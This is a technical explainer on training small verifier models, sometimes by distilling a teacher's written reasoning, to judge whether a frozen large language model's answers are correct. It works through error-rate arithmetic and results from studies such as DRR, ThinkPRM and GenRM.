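# Checking a Large Frozen Language Model with a Small Verifier, and Whether to Train the Verifier on Distilled Reasoning

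## What a small verifier does and what distillation adds

Large language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. One remedy is to train a second, smaller model, the *verifier*, to read a question and the large model's proposed answer and predict whether the answer is correct. The verifier does not receive the true answer, which is unavailable in ordinary use. The large model is called the *frozen model* because its weights (the numerical parameters that fix its behaviour) do not change. A rule then determines what the system does with each verdict. If the verifier accepts the answer, the system can show it to the user. If the verifier rejects it, the system can run the frozen model again, give no answer, or send the question to a stronger model or a person, which is called *escalation*.

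There are practical reasons not to retrain the large model. Many of the strongest models are available only through a paid interface, so customers don't have the weights. If an organisation has approved a particular version, retraining it would require new approval. Retraining a model with hundreds of billions of parameters also costs far more than training one with fewer than a billion.

Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Introspection*, built such a system around two frozen models, OpenAI's GPT-4 and the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3. Their verifier, a Flan-T5 model with 783 million parameters, labelled each answer "accept" or "reject". After a rejection, the frozen model tried again with its earlier attempts added to the prompt. On four question-answering tests combined, this loop raised Llama 3's score from 72.5% to 81.8% and GPT-4's from 86.1% to 87.9%. Retraining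 Llama 3 itself with LoRA, which saves computation by adjusting only a small set of added weights, gave 79.8%. Llama 3's gains probably overstate the verifier's ability somewhat, because two of the tests, WinoGrande and PIQA, offer only two options per question, so rejecting one answer points the model to the other. Llama 3 improved most on WinoGrande, from 59.0% to 77.0%.

### Kinds of verifier, and where distillation comes in

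A *scoring verifier*, which researchers usually call discriminative, outputs only a number or a label. In an early example, *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier* (2022) uses DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier with a few hundred million parameters, to estimate the probability that a piece of reasoning leads to the correct answer. The training examples were solutions sampled from a language model, labeled positive if their final answer matched the known one. At test time, the system added up the scores of all solutions that reached the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total, so a few high-scoring solutions could outvote a larger number of low-scoring ones.

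A *reasoning verifier*, which researchers call generative, writes out its checking, the *verification chain*, before it gives a verdict. It can still produce a score. In *Generative Verifiers* (2024), the score is the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes" once the chain is complete. Since two chains for the same answer may differ, the method can sample several and average their scores. This takes more computation per check, but it lets the user trade computation for accuracy, which a scoring verifier does not allow because it has a single fixed output.

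Verifiers also differ in how much text each verdict covers. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes outcome reward models, which judge a solution as a whole, from process reward models, which judge its steps. They are called reward models because they often supply the reward when researchers train a solver. A *step-by-step verifier* is a process reward model, and it can be either the scoring type, which outputs only a number for each step, or the reasoning type, which writes its reasons.

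*Distillation* means training one model, usually a smaller one, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*. These outputs are often long written reasoning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) examines a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model could solve problems that the model it started from could not. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own correct answers, did not produce this gain. The distilled model solved problems rather than checking them, so the result shows that a small model can learn new ways to solve problems from a large model's written reasoning, but not whether it can learn ways to check solutions too.

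The teacher can give a verifier bare verdicts or whole verification chains to learn from, and most of the argument about distillation concerns the chains. Yang and colleagues use "distillation" more loosely, for collecting the frozen model's attempts. Their verifier learned only to predict "accept" or "reject", not to write reasoning, and the labels came from comparing the attempts with known answers.

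The material for training can come from three places:

- **The frozen model's own attempts.** Developers run the frozen model on questions with known answers and compare. Every attempt becomes a labelled example of the sort of output the verifier will meet later. The frozen model can also act as its own teacher and write the verification chains.
- **A third and stronger model.** It can write checks that the frozen model could not. But as Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, point out, this becomes infeasible once the model that needs checking is itself at the frontier.
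- **A pool of other verifiers.** Their combined verdicts can serve as labels. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, mention a framework of this kind by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, which combines weak verifiers to approach the quality of a strong one. Pooling helps only so far as the members make different mistakes.

### The two error rates and verifier gain

Suppose a frozen model answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. A verifier then accepts 95% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

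| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

The *false-accept rate* is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, here 60 out of 200, or 30%. The *false-reject rate* is the share of right answers that it rejects, here 40 out of 800, or 5%. Of the 820 accepted answers, 760 are right, which is 92.7%, compared with 80% without the verifier. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the *verifier gain*, which is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the frozen model's answers, here 12.7 percentage points. The verifier catches 140 errors but also rejects 40 right answers.

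With a little algebra the gain can be written in terms of three quantities. Let *a* be the frozen model's accuracy, *t* the share of right answers that the verifier accepts (one minus the false-reject rate) and *f* the false-accept rate. Then

gain = *a*(1 − *a*)(*t* − *f*) / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

The denominator is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. The gain is positive only if the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones (*t* > *f*). It also depends heavily on the frozen model's accuracy. With the same two error rates, a frozen model that is right half the time would gain 26 points, and one that is right 95% of the time would gain only 3.4. The 3.4-point figure may be optimistic, because it assumes that the verifier's error rates stay the same when the frozen model is more accurate. Song and colleagues observe that the few remaining errors of a very accurate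 model are likely to be subtle and therefore harder for a verifier to catch.

The verifier's own accuracy is a poor guide to how much it helps. In the example, it gives the correct verdict on 900 of 1,000 answers, but a verifier that accepted every answer would be correct on 800 and contribute nothing. Verifier gain is also an incomplete measure, because it ignores how many answers the verifier accepts. A verifier that accepted only ten answers, all of them right, would have a gain of 20 points but leave 990 questions for the rule to handle.

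Lu and colleagues justify the measure by considering a frozen model that keeps producing answers until the verifier accepts one. As the number of allowed attempts grows, the accuracy of the final answer approaches the accuracy of accepted answers. They tested this on 144 solver-verifier pairs, with up to ten attempts per question, and found that the calculated gain predicted the real one well. Their verifiers were general-purpose models that followed a prompt, with no training for the task, and many were at least as large as the solver. The same calculation applies to a small distilled verifier, but the size of the gains may differ.

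### When checking is easier than solving

The idea that a small model could usefully check a large one relies on the fact that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,633 takes some trial and error, but anyone can confirm that 89 × 97 gives the right product. Similarly, a person can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeats in the rows, columns and boxes, without having to solve it. Computer scientists use the name NP for problems whose solutions are quick to verify. Scientific American's *The Math Mystery That Connects Sudoku, Flight Schedules and Protein Folding* explains that for many of these problems, nobody knows a quick way to find a solution. Whether such methods exist is the P versus NP question.

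Recalling a fact offers no such shortcut, because a model without outside sources needs the same knowledge to check who won an election as to answer the question. Song and colleagues tested this by having models score their own answers and keeping only the best-scored ones. On 3,610 trivia questions, Qwen-2 models of up to 72 billion parameters gained less than one point from the filtering, although the largest got 41% of the questions right before it. Lu and colleagues tested a wider set of tasks and also found larger gains on logic puzzles and school mathematics than on tests of general or scientific knowledge.

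However, a small model cannot always carry out a check, even when checking is easier than solving in theory. When Song and colleagues gave the Qwen-2 models 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, the 72-billion-parameter model solved only 8.8% of them, and filtering by its own checks added 17 points, while the 7-billion-parameter model gained nothing. Checking the rows and columns without error evidently takes some reasoning skill that the smaller models lacked. They also paired different models on school mathematics and found that the gain rose with the verifier's capability and fell with the solver's. Using a smaller model to check a larger one did not always produce a gain. None of these models was trained as a verifier, so the results are a reason for caution about small models in general, but they don't show how much training could help.

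Checking facts is also less hopeless than the trivia result suggests. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, taught invented facts to eight open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. GPT 5.4 showed the same gap. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right about half the time, but when shown scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the incorrect ones.

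The two findings are compatible because the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied the incorrect scores themselves, while the wrong answers in the trivia test were the model's own, and so presumably ones it already found plausible. A verifier checks a frozen model's errors, which should be harder to reject than made-up ones, though perhaps not as hard as its own. Davidson and colleagues also found that models tended to accept both the old answer and the new one after an update to a fact. In the GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 families, they found that the smaller, distilled models had kept more of their ability to accept true statements than to reject false ones, which in a verifier would mean a higher false-accept rate.

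### The 2021 experiment on school mathematics

Much of the later work builds on an experiment at OpenAI. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems that take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. GPT-3 models did poorly on them even after fine-tuning (further training on problems of the same type). An early mistake in a solution was enough to make the rest wrong.

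OpenAI fine-tuned a solver for only two passes through the training problems, because longer training made its solutions too similar. It then sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. A second model, the verifier, learned to predict these labels. For a new problem, the solver again produced 100 solutions, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. With 6 billion parameters in each model, the system slightly outperformed a fine-tuned solver with 175 billion. OpenAI estimated that adding the verifier helped about as much as making the solver thirty times larger. In its summary, OpenAI reported that the system scored 55% on a test where a small sample of children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. With too few training problems, the verifier didn't help, probably because it memorised the answers.

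The verifier in this experiment ranked solutions rather than accepting or rejecting each one. A verifier that scores every solution too high can still rank the best one first, but with a fixed threshold it would accept too many wrong solutions. Results improved up to about 400 solutions per problem and then got worse, because a longer list is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier mistakenly scores highly.

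Cobbe and colleagues used a solver and a verifier of the same size by default. When they varied the two sizes separately, a large solver with a small verifier did much better than a small solver with a large verifier. This result supports using a small verifier only weakly, because a larger solver gets more problems right with or without a check. The comparison measures how well the pair performs, and gives little evidence of how many errors the small verifier caught. Cobbe and colleagues suspected that their verifiers relied on "relatively coarse heuristics" more than on thorough checking.

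The experiment used no distillation. The verifier learned from known answers, without a teacher to show it what was wrong with a solution. Some labels were misleading because a solution that reached the right number by faulty reasoning counted as correct. In later work on the same benchmark, GSM8K, *TinyGSM* (2023) used a larger model, GPT-3.5, to generate 12.3 million problems with Python solutions. A solver and a verifier of 1.3 billion parameters each then reached 81.5% on GSM8K.

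Distilling reasoning into a small verifier should produce checks that take little compute and are readable, because the verifier writes out its reasons. But the verifier may copy the teacher's mistakes along with its methods. If the teacher is the frozen model, those are the mistakes the verifier was supposed to catch, and they may become *blind spots*, kinds of error that it accepts nearly every time.

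## Turning a model's reasoning into training data for a verifier

One way to keep a teacher's mistaken judgments out of a verifier is to train it on the frozen model's attempts, marked right or wrong using an answer key. Yang and colleagues, whose system appeared in the previous section, call this method Distillation-Reinforcement-Reasoning (DRR). ThinkPRM instead uses a teacher's written judgments but discards those whose verdicts disagree with human labels.

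### DRR: attempts labelled by an answer key

DRR builds its training set from ordinary question-answering datasets. For each question:

1. The frozen model writes an answer and a short rationale.
2. If the answer matches the known one, a program stores the question, any earlier attempts, the answer and the rationale with the label "accept", and goes on to the next question.
3. If the answer is wrong, the program stores the same items with the label "reject", adds the failed attempt to the prompt and asks the frozen model to try again.
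4. After four failed attempts, the program gives up on the question.

A question that the frozen model gets right on its third try yields two "reject" examples and one "accept". This process produces many rejects, so Yang and colleagues discarded some, leaving 35,666 training examples from Llama 3 and 30,216 from GPT-4. They trained the Flan-T5 verifier on all four datasets at once. After training, the verifier judges answers in place of the answer key, and the frozen model gets up to five attempts. If the verifier rejects all five, the system gives no answer.

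For each example *x* (the question, earlier attempts, answer and rationale), the verifier assigns a probability P(*y* | *x*) to each label *y*. Training minimises a weighted cross-entropy loss:

loss = −average of *w*<sub>y</sub> log P(*y* | *x*), where *y* is the true label.

The loss is large when the verifier gives the true label a low probability, and the weight *w*<sub>y</sub> sets how much each kind of error counts. Yang's team wanted false accepts to count for more. A false accept ends the loop with a wrong answer, but the frozen model can still give the right answer again after a false reject.

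To see which weight has to be larger, suppose that answers of a certain kind are right with probability *p*. The loss is smallest when the verifier gives "accept" the probability

*w*<sub>A</sub>*p* / (*w*<sub>A</sub>*p* + *w*<sub>R</sub>(1 − *p*)),

where *w*<sub>A</sub> is the weight on "accept" examples and *w*<sub>R</sub> the weight on "reject" examples. This is above one half only if *p* is above *w*<sub>R</sub> / (*w*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>R</sub>). With equal weights, the verifier accepts answers that are more likely right than wrong. With a triple weight on "reject", it accepts only those with more than a 75% chance of being right.

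The paper puts the triple weight on "accept", which would lower the threshold for accepting to 25% and produce more false accepts. This is probably a mistake, because an earlier version, *Reinforcing Thinking through Reasoning-Enhanced Reward Models* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), gives the triple weight to "reject". In that version, the weighting raised Llama 3's accuracy on one dataset, OpenBookQA, from 75.2% to 77.4%. The direction of the weighting is worth checking before reimplementing the method.

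### What DRR's results support

DRR's gains vary considerably between tests. In the table, "fine-tuned" means Llama 3 itself was trained on the same amount of data, with no verifier.

| Accuracy, % (options per question) | Llama 3 alone | Llama 3 fine-tuned | Llama 3 + verifier | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 + verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (5) | 73.5 | 77.2 | 82.3 | 83.5 | 86.2 |
| OpenBookQA (4) | 70.0 | 80.6 | 81.2 | 91.2 | 91.2 |
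| WinoGrande (2) | 59.0 | 76.4 | 77.0 | 74.6 | 79.5 |
| PIQA (2) | 78.1 | 82.0 | 83.6 | 91.1 | 91.5 |
| All questions | 72.5 | 79.8 | 81.8 | 86.1 | 87.9 |

The verifier's two-point lead over fine-tuning comes mostly from CommonsenseQA. On OpenBookQA and WinoGrande, the lead is 0.6 points. The verifier made almost no difference for GPT-4 on OpenBookQA and PIQA, where GPT-4 was already right 91% of the time.

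Yang and colleagues describe the design as annotation-free. Nobody has to label the reasoning, but the method needs a set of correct answers to start. The test questions come from the same four datasets as the training questions, so it is unclear how well the verifier would handle unfamiliar kinds of questions. Yang's team list law, medicine and science as areas still to explore.

It is also unclear whether the verifier learned to recognise the frozen model's errors or just learned to answer the test questions. On a two-option question, judging an answer is the same task as choosing one. A Flan-T5 trained on thousands of labelled WinoGrande attempts may have become decent at WinoGrande, in which case it would correct Llama 3 without having learned anything about how Llama 3 goes wrong. Training the same Flan-T5 to answer the questions directly would help test this, but the paper doesn't include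 that comparison.

DRR's data collection also gives the verifier a shortcut. Collection stops at the first right answer, so every earlier attempt in a stored history is wrong. On a two-option question, the other option is therefore always right after one rejection, and the verifier can learn to accept any change of answer without using the rationale. In real use, the verifier will sometimes reject a right first answer, and if it has learned this shortcut, it would then accept the wrong option.

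The results fit this suspicion. Besides accuracy, the paper reports a score that deducts a point for each wrong answer and nothing for a missing one. We can use the two figures to calculate how often the system gave no answer. With Llama 3, it gave none on 0.9% of CommonsenseQA questions, 0.6% of OpenBookQA questions and almost no WinoGrande or PIQA questions. About 23% of WinoGrande questions therefore ended with the verifier accepting a wrong answer. DRR improved accuracy by making the frozen model try again, and it hardly ever withheld a wrong answer.

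For the same reason, the paper's measure of the verifier's decisions adds little information beyond plain accuracy. It counts a decision as correct if the system gives a right answer or withholds a wrong one. With Llama 3, it averaged 81.4% over the four tests, compared with 81.0% for plain accuracy, and the few withheld answers account for the difference. The paper does not report false-accept or false-reject rates.

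A larger verifier withheld answers more often. In the earlier version's test on OpenBookQA, Yang and colleagues replaced the 783-million-parameter Flan-T5 with one of 2.85 billion, both trained on that dataset alone. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.0%, and by the same arithmetic the share of questions with a wrong final answer fell from 24.2% to 13.4%, with 6.6% left unanswered. The small verifier reached about the same accuracy, 81.2%, when trained on all four datasets. More varied data may therefore substitute for size, although this comparison comes from one test of 500 questions.

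### ThinkPRM: written checks filtered by human labels

DRR's verifier gives only a label. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses distillation to train a verifier, called ThinkPRM, that writes out its check of each step. The training data started from PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset in which people marked individual steps of model-written solutions to competition mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. The teacher, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters called QwQ-32B-Preview, was given a problem and all or the beginning of a solution, but not the human labels. It criticised each step in turn and ended each criticism with "correct" or "incorrect".

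The researchers sampled four verification chains per solution and kept a chain only if it met three conditions:

- It gave a verdict on every step in the required format, so that a program could extract it.
- Every verdict matched the human label.
- It was at most 4,096 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word).

They also kept the numbers of right and wrong solutions roughly equal. They stopped at 1,000 chains, 486 for right solutions and 514 for wrong ones, with about 8,000 step labels in total.

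The students had 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek had already distilled the three smaller ones from the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. The largest was QwQ itself, trained on its own filtered reasoning chains. Training the 14-billion-parameter student took only an hour and a half on a single GPU.

For comparison, Khalifa and colleagues trained scoring verifiers from the same base models on all of PRM800K, which has 712,000 step labels on 98,000 solutions. ThinkPRM outscored them by up to 8 points on ProcessBench, a benchmark of mathematical solutions in which the first wrong step is known. The researchers also used the verifiers to guide a solver, by scoring possible next steps and continuing from the best. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the solver, the 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM beat the scoring verifier trained from the same base model by about 5 points on problems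 from MATH-500, a set of competition problems.

The advantage held outside mathematics, although the training chains were all mathematical. ThinkPRM led by 8 points when the verifiers chose among sampled answers to graduate-level physics questions, and by 4.5 points on programming problems. The physics solver had 32 billion parameters and the verifier had 14 billion, so the physics result is one of the few in which a smaller distilled verifier helps a larger model. All three tests favored ThinkPRM, but they were too small to measure its lead precisely. The lead was about seven of 86 questions in physics, five of 100 problems in mathematics, and nine of 200 in programming.

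The ratio of 8,000 labels to 712,000 also slightly overstates how much less supervision ThinkPRM needs. The 8,000 includes only labels on chains that passed the filter, but the filter also needed labels to reject the others. Each chain also gives ThinkPRM about a thousand tokens of reasoning from a 32-billion-parameter teacher model, and the scoring verifier had no such reasoning to train on. ThinkPRM needs far less human labelling, but the teacher's reasoning replaces some of it.

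### Better judgment or tidier output

A model prompted to check solutions can fail for reasons other than poor judgment. It may solve the problem itself without giving a verdict, or repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. In tests of the untrained 14-billion-parameter model, Khalifa and colleagues found that accurate chains were mostly under 3,000 tokens, while many inaccurate ones were between 7,000 and 8,000, close to the limit. Training on short, well-formed chains should prevent many of these failures, whether or not it improves the model's judgment.

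The table shows how the four models did on the hardest ProcessBench problems, which come from mathematical olympiads, before and after training. F1 is a score out of 100 that is high only if the verifier handles both right and wrong solutions well. Random guessing scores 39.1. An output is unusable if no verdict can be extracted from it.

| Parameters | F1, prompted only | Unusable outputs | F1, after training | Unusable outputs |
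|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 5.0 | 51.4% | 76.3 | 1.4% |
| 7 billion | 44.8 | 18.2% | 73.4 | 1.1% |
| 14 billion | 72.8 | 13.3% | 87.3 | 2.3% |
| 32 billion (the teacher) | 50.6 | 7.9% | 73.1 | 15.1% |

The smallest model's 71-point gain is the most striking and the hardest to interpret, because the model could barely do the task before training. It scored far below chance, and half of its outputs were unusable. For the 14-billion-parameter model, F1 rose by 14.5 points while the share of unusable outputs fell by 11 points. The drop in unusable outputs could account for most of that gain, although the two figures can't be subtracted because F1 is not a simple percentage of correct verdicts.

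The clearest sign of better judgment is the teacher's F1, which rose by 22.5 points after training on its own filtered chains. Tidier output can't explain the gain, because more of the teacher's outputs became unusable. A better prompt can explain part of it. Asking the untrained teacher to find the first wrong step, instead of only asking whether the solution was right, raised its F1 from 50.6 to 65.4. The trained teacher scored about 8 points higher than that. The same prompt change raised the untrained 14-billion-parameter model's F1 from 72.8 to 77.7.

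The 14-billion-parameter student was also better than its teacher, QwQ, both before training (72.8 against 50.6) and after, which is odd for distillation. Its good judgment therefore can't have come from QwQ. The thousand reasoning chains probably taught it to use abilities it already had by going through the steps in order, committing to a verdict on each and stopping. To find out whether distillation has added judgment, a developer should compare the trained verifier with an untrained one given the best available prompt, and report unusable outputs separately.

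### What a correctness filter lets through

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether filtering chains by every step verdict produces a better verifier than filtering by the final verdict alone. From a larger set of chains, they kept 65,000 whose step verdicts all matched the human labels. With a looser filter, which checked only the verdict on the whole solution, as in *Generative Verifiers*, they kept 128,000. Despite having almost twice as many examples, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier trained on the looser set was substantially worse at guiding a solver on MATH-500 than one trained on the stricter set. If the two filters drew on the same pool of chains, as seems likely, about half of the chains with a correct overall verdict contained at least one wrong step verdict.

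Even the stricter filter checks only a chain's verdicts, not the reasoning behind them. If a solution is entirely right, a chain that marks every step "correct" without checking any of them will pass. Nearly half of ThinkPRM's training solutions were right, and the filter could do little to remove such chains there. It is stronger on wrong solutions, where a chain must identify the same faulty step as the human labeller. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that spurious chains may remain.

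The problem is worse for verifiers than for solvers because a verifier that reasons badly can still guess between "accept" and "reject", while a solver that reasons badly will rarely reach the right number. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. When models solved MATH-500 problems, right answers with invalid reasoning were very rare. When models chose the better of two responses, a right choice came with a flawed critique 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter distilled judge. The gap between the two tasks is large, although the study counted a critique as flawed if it missed a human reviewer's main points, so some of these critiques may have given other good reasons.

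Rewarding only correct verdicts can make a judge's reasons worse. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train judges to choose between two responses. Judges rewarded only for their choice gave about 25% of the reasons that human experts had given. Judges rewarded for their reasons as well gave 37%, and they also chose correctly more often, by 3 points on one benchmark and 7 on another. However, most developers have no expert reasons to compare against, and collecting them costs more than collecting verdicts.

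*FaithLens* (2025) uses a less demanding test to train a model that detects claims unsupported by a source text. After discarding examples with a wrong label, it keeps an explanation only if adding it to the input raises the probability that the model being trained, such as an 8-billion-parameter Llama, assigns to the right label. This removes irrelevant or misleading explanations. It would not remove a bad but persuasive argument for the right label, since that also raises the label's probability. The method then filters for diversity, because the earlier filters can leave a set dominated by a few tasks and kinds of error.

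### Chains written with the answer in view

Filtering discards examples, especially the hard ones. If the teacher never detects a particular error, no chain about it survives, and the student may not learn to detect it either. One possible remedy is to show the teacher the right answer and ask it to write reasoning that leads there, so that every chain passes the filter.

*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this practice on models that solve problems. Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, wrote solutions to 935 mathematics problems twice, once from the problem alone and once after being shown the answer and asked to reach it. The researchers kept only correct solutions and trained a copy of the model on each set. On MATH-500, the copy trained on ordinary solutions scored 95.1%, almost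 the same as the original model, while the copy trained on answer-conditioned solutions scored 78.9%, or 16.2 points lower. Accuracy did not fall on the easiest problems, but it fell 27 points on olympiad-qualifying problems from the American AIME competition.

The answer-conditioned solutions tended to state the answer early and then justify it. The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47% of them, compared with 27% of the ordinary solutions. In the solutions with early answers, the line that first stated the answer made up about 1.4% of the text, and deleting only that line raised the score of a model trained on them from 64.2% to 88.8%. Models trained on answer-conditioned solutions also tended to state the answer early, and they more often failed to finish, perhaps because they had not been trained to search for an unknown answer.

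Showing the model the answer did much less harm than telling it to argue towards that answer. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to derive the result first, the student scored 90.7%, and with two more neutral instructions it scored 93.7% and 94.3%. Showing the answer only for problems that the model had failed on its own still lowered the score by 4 points.

These results concern solvers, and it is unclear how far they apply to verifiers. Lee and colleagues found a similar loss in programming but none on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science, where the model selects an option and needs little derivation. A verdict is also a choice between options, which suggests that a verifier might lose little. But a verification chain is supposed to find the error, and a teacher that is given the true answer can skip the search and write "this is wrong, because the answer should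 be 42". A student that isn't given the answer can imitate this only by making one up.

No experiment has yet directly compared verifiers trained on reasoning written with and without sight of the solution, but Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) used the first kind in *Critique to Verify*. They showed a small teacher model the true solution, told it not to mention that it had seen one, and kept its critiques when the verdict was right. They then trained verifiers of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to help solvers of the same sizes. After training on the critiques alone, the verifiers did about as well as a simple majority vote over 16 answers (55.5% against 55.7% with the smaller pair, and 62.2% against 61.8% with the larger). Reinforcement learning then raised the results to 58.2% and 63.0%. The critiques may still have prepared the models for reinforcement learning, as the researchers intended.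 But they didn't train a verifier on critiques written without the solution, so we can't tell whether seeing it did any harm.

Until someone runs that test, it is safer to follow ThinkPRM, where the teacher reasons without seeing the labels and a program then uses them to filter its chains. If too few chains for the hard errors survive, the developer can sample more, or show the teacher the answer but tell it to check the solution independently first.

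### How many labels, whose attempts, and what balance

A few thousand step labels can be enough to train a reasoning verifier if its base model already reasons well, as ThinkPRM's did. More labels help mainly with the kind of question they come from. When Khalifa and colleagues increased the number of training chains from 1,000 to 65,000, results on MATH-500 improved but results outside mathematics got somewhat worse. If the steps are unlabelled, developers can estimate the labels by having a solver continue from each step many times and counting how often it reaches the known answer. If there is also no answer key, they can combine the verdicts of several weaker verifiers.

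*Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a step-by-step verifier without any labels, using a language model's own estimates of where the first error lies. On all four parts of ProcessBench, the verifier located errors better than the same base model did when prompted as a judge. But all of the supervision comes from the model, so nothing in the training would correct an error that the model consistently treats as a valid step. A small labelled set is therefore still worth having, if only to test the verifier.

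DRR trains the verifier on the frozen model's own answers, so the verifier sees the errors it will have to catch. ThinkPRM's training solutions came from neither the Llama nor the Qwen models that it later checked, but it still helped them, evidently because errors in mathematics have enough in common across models. No study has compared the two sources directly. For a verifier that will check one particular model, that model's own attempts seem the better default, but collecting errors takes more questions as the model improves. If the model is right 95% of the time, a developer needs 20,000 questions with known answers to collect 1,000 first-attempt errors. Retrying, as DRR does, produces more wrong answers per question, but these differ somewhat from first-attempt errors because the model wrote them after learning that its previous answer was wrong.

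**Balance.** All three methods even out the numbers of right and wrong examples to some degree. *Critique to Verify* reports that without balancing, most critiques were of wrong solutions, and the verifier drifted towards calling everything false during reinforcement learning. The paper's method therefore balances the two classes and concentrates on questions that the solver got right less than 60% of the time, so that the verifier would learn to recognise right answers that a majority vote would miss.

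Balanced training calibrates the verifier's probabilities for a model that is wrong half the time. Suppose the verifier gives an answer a 25% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 3. If the frozen model is right 90% of the time, the odds should be nine times higher, 3 to 1, or a 75% chance. A verifier that rejects everything below 50% would reject this answer. Extra weight on "reject" examples, as in DRR, also lowers the verifier's probabilities. The developer can correct for both effects by setting the acceptance threshold on a separate sample of the frozen model's answers, with right and wrong answers in their natural proportions.

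## Choosing the kind of verifier and training it

A developer needs a number from the verifier to set an acceptance threshold. Some verifiers output one directly. Others check the answer in writing or pick the better of two answers, and the developer has to derive a number from that output.

### Scores, written checks and preferences

A scoring verifier takes a question and a proposed answer, together written as *x*, and computes a probability that the answer is right. As in DRR, training minimises a loss that penalises a low probability for the true label. Each training example has a label for whether the answer was right, but no explanation of why.

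A reasoning verifier learns as any language model does, by predicting the next token of a text. The text is a verification chain followed by a verdict such as "Yes" or "No". If its tokens are *v*<sub>1</sub>, *v*<sub>2</sub> and so on, then

loss = −sum over *t* of log P(*v*<sub>t</sub> | *x*, *v*<sub>1</sub>, …, *v*<sub>t−1</sub>).

At test time, the verifier writes its own chain *c*, and the score is P("Yes" | *x*, *c*), which *Generative Verifiers* averages over 32 chains by default. The training loss weights every token equally, and the verdict is only one token in a chain of several hundred, so the verifier is trained mostly to reproduce the teacher's wording.

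A preference verifier reads two answers, A and B, and names the better one. Training raises the probability of the correct letter. The score for A is P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)), and with more than two answers, the developer can average each answer's scores over its comparisons. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 calls, while scoring each answer separately takes eight. Preferences are useful for choosing among answers but a poor basis for accepting or rejecting one, because both answers in a pair may be wrong.

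### Generative Verifiers and the written form

*Generative Verifiers*, a Google DeepMind paper, describes GenRM, the design that most current reasoning verifiers follow. Researchers had already trained models to write critiques, often from human examples, but GenRM learned from critiques that a model wrote.

For school mathematics, Gemini 1.0 Pro was both the frozen model and the teacher. It solved problems from GSM8K and then checked its own solutions with a correct reference solution in view. A program discarded the checks with the wrong verdict. The verifier, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, trained on the remaining checks without seeing the references. It also trained on correct solutions, which improved its checking as long as they did not make up too much of the data.

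Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 73% to 93.4% when the trained verifier chose among several of Gemini's solutions to each problem. The verifier also chose better than Gemini did when prompted to check solutions without a reference. Most of GenRM's advantage over scoring verifiers comes from the written checks, since a version trained to answer only "Yes" or "No" did about as well as a scoring verifier, or slightly better.

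Written checks helped more on harder problems. With verifiers trained only on school mathematics, GenRM beat the scoring verifier by 91.1% to 90.6% on elementary questions and by 56.1% to 53.0% on college mathematics. One school problem shows how a written check can help. Two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both, and the solution gave the price of the pair as $8 instead of $16. The scoring verifier gave this solution a score of 0.999. GenRM worked out the price, found the mistake and gave the solution a score of 0.0015.

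GenRM also directly tested whether the teacher should see a correct solution. The evidence against showing one came from models that solve problems, but verifiers did significantly better when trained on checks written with a reference solution in view than on checks written without one. The filter probably explains part of this benefit, because it lets a bad check through whenever the teacher guesses the right verdict. A reference helps the teacher find the real error. ThinkPRM's teacher needed a reference less because it was a stronger reasoner and its filter checked every step.

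*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how methods for training verifiers have changed. Developers first trained verifiers to imitate written checks, then trained them on pairs of better and worse outputs, and more recently used reinforcement learning. Imitation is still used, as in ThinkPRM.

### Mid-Harness: an untrained copy, a distilled copy and the teacher

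*Mid-Harness* (Kang, Hachiuma and colleagues at NVIDIA, September 2026) measures separately what an untrained verifier, a distilled one and the teacher contribute. The experiment uses a frozen 9-billion-parameter agent, TMAX-9B, which carries out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. A bad command, such as one that installs the wrong package, can spoil the steps that follow, so the verifier has to act before the command runs. At each step the agent proposes eight commands, the verifier picks one, and the surrounding software runs it. The verifier sees the task, the history and the proposals, but not the agent's reasoning for them.

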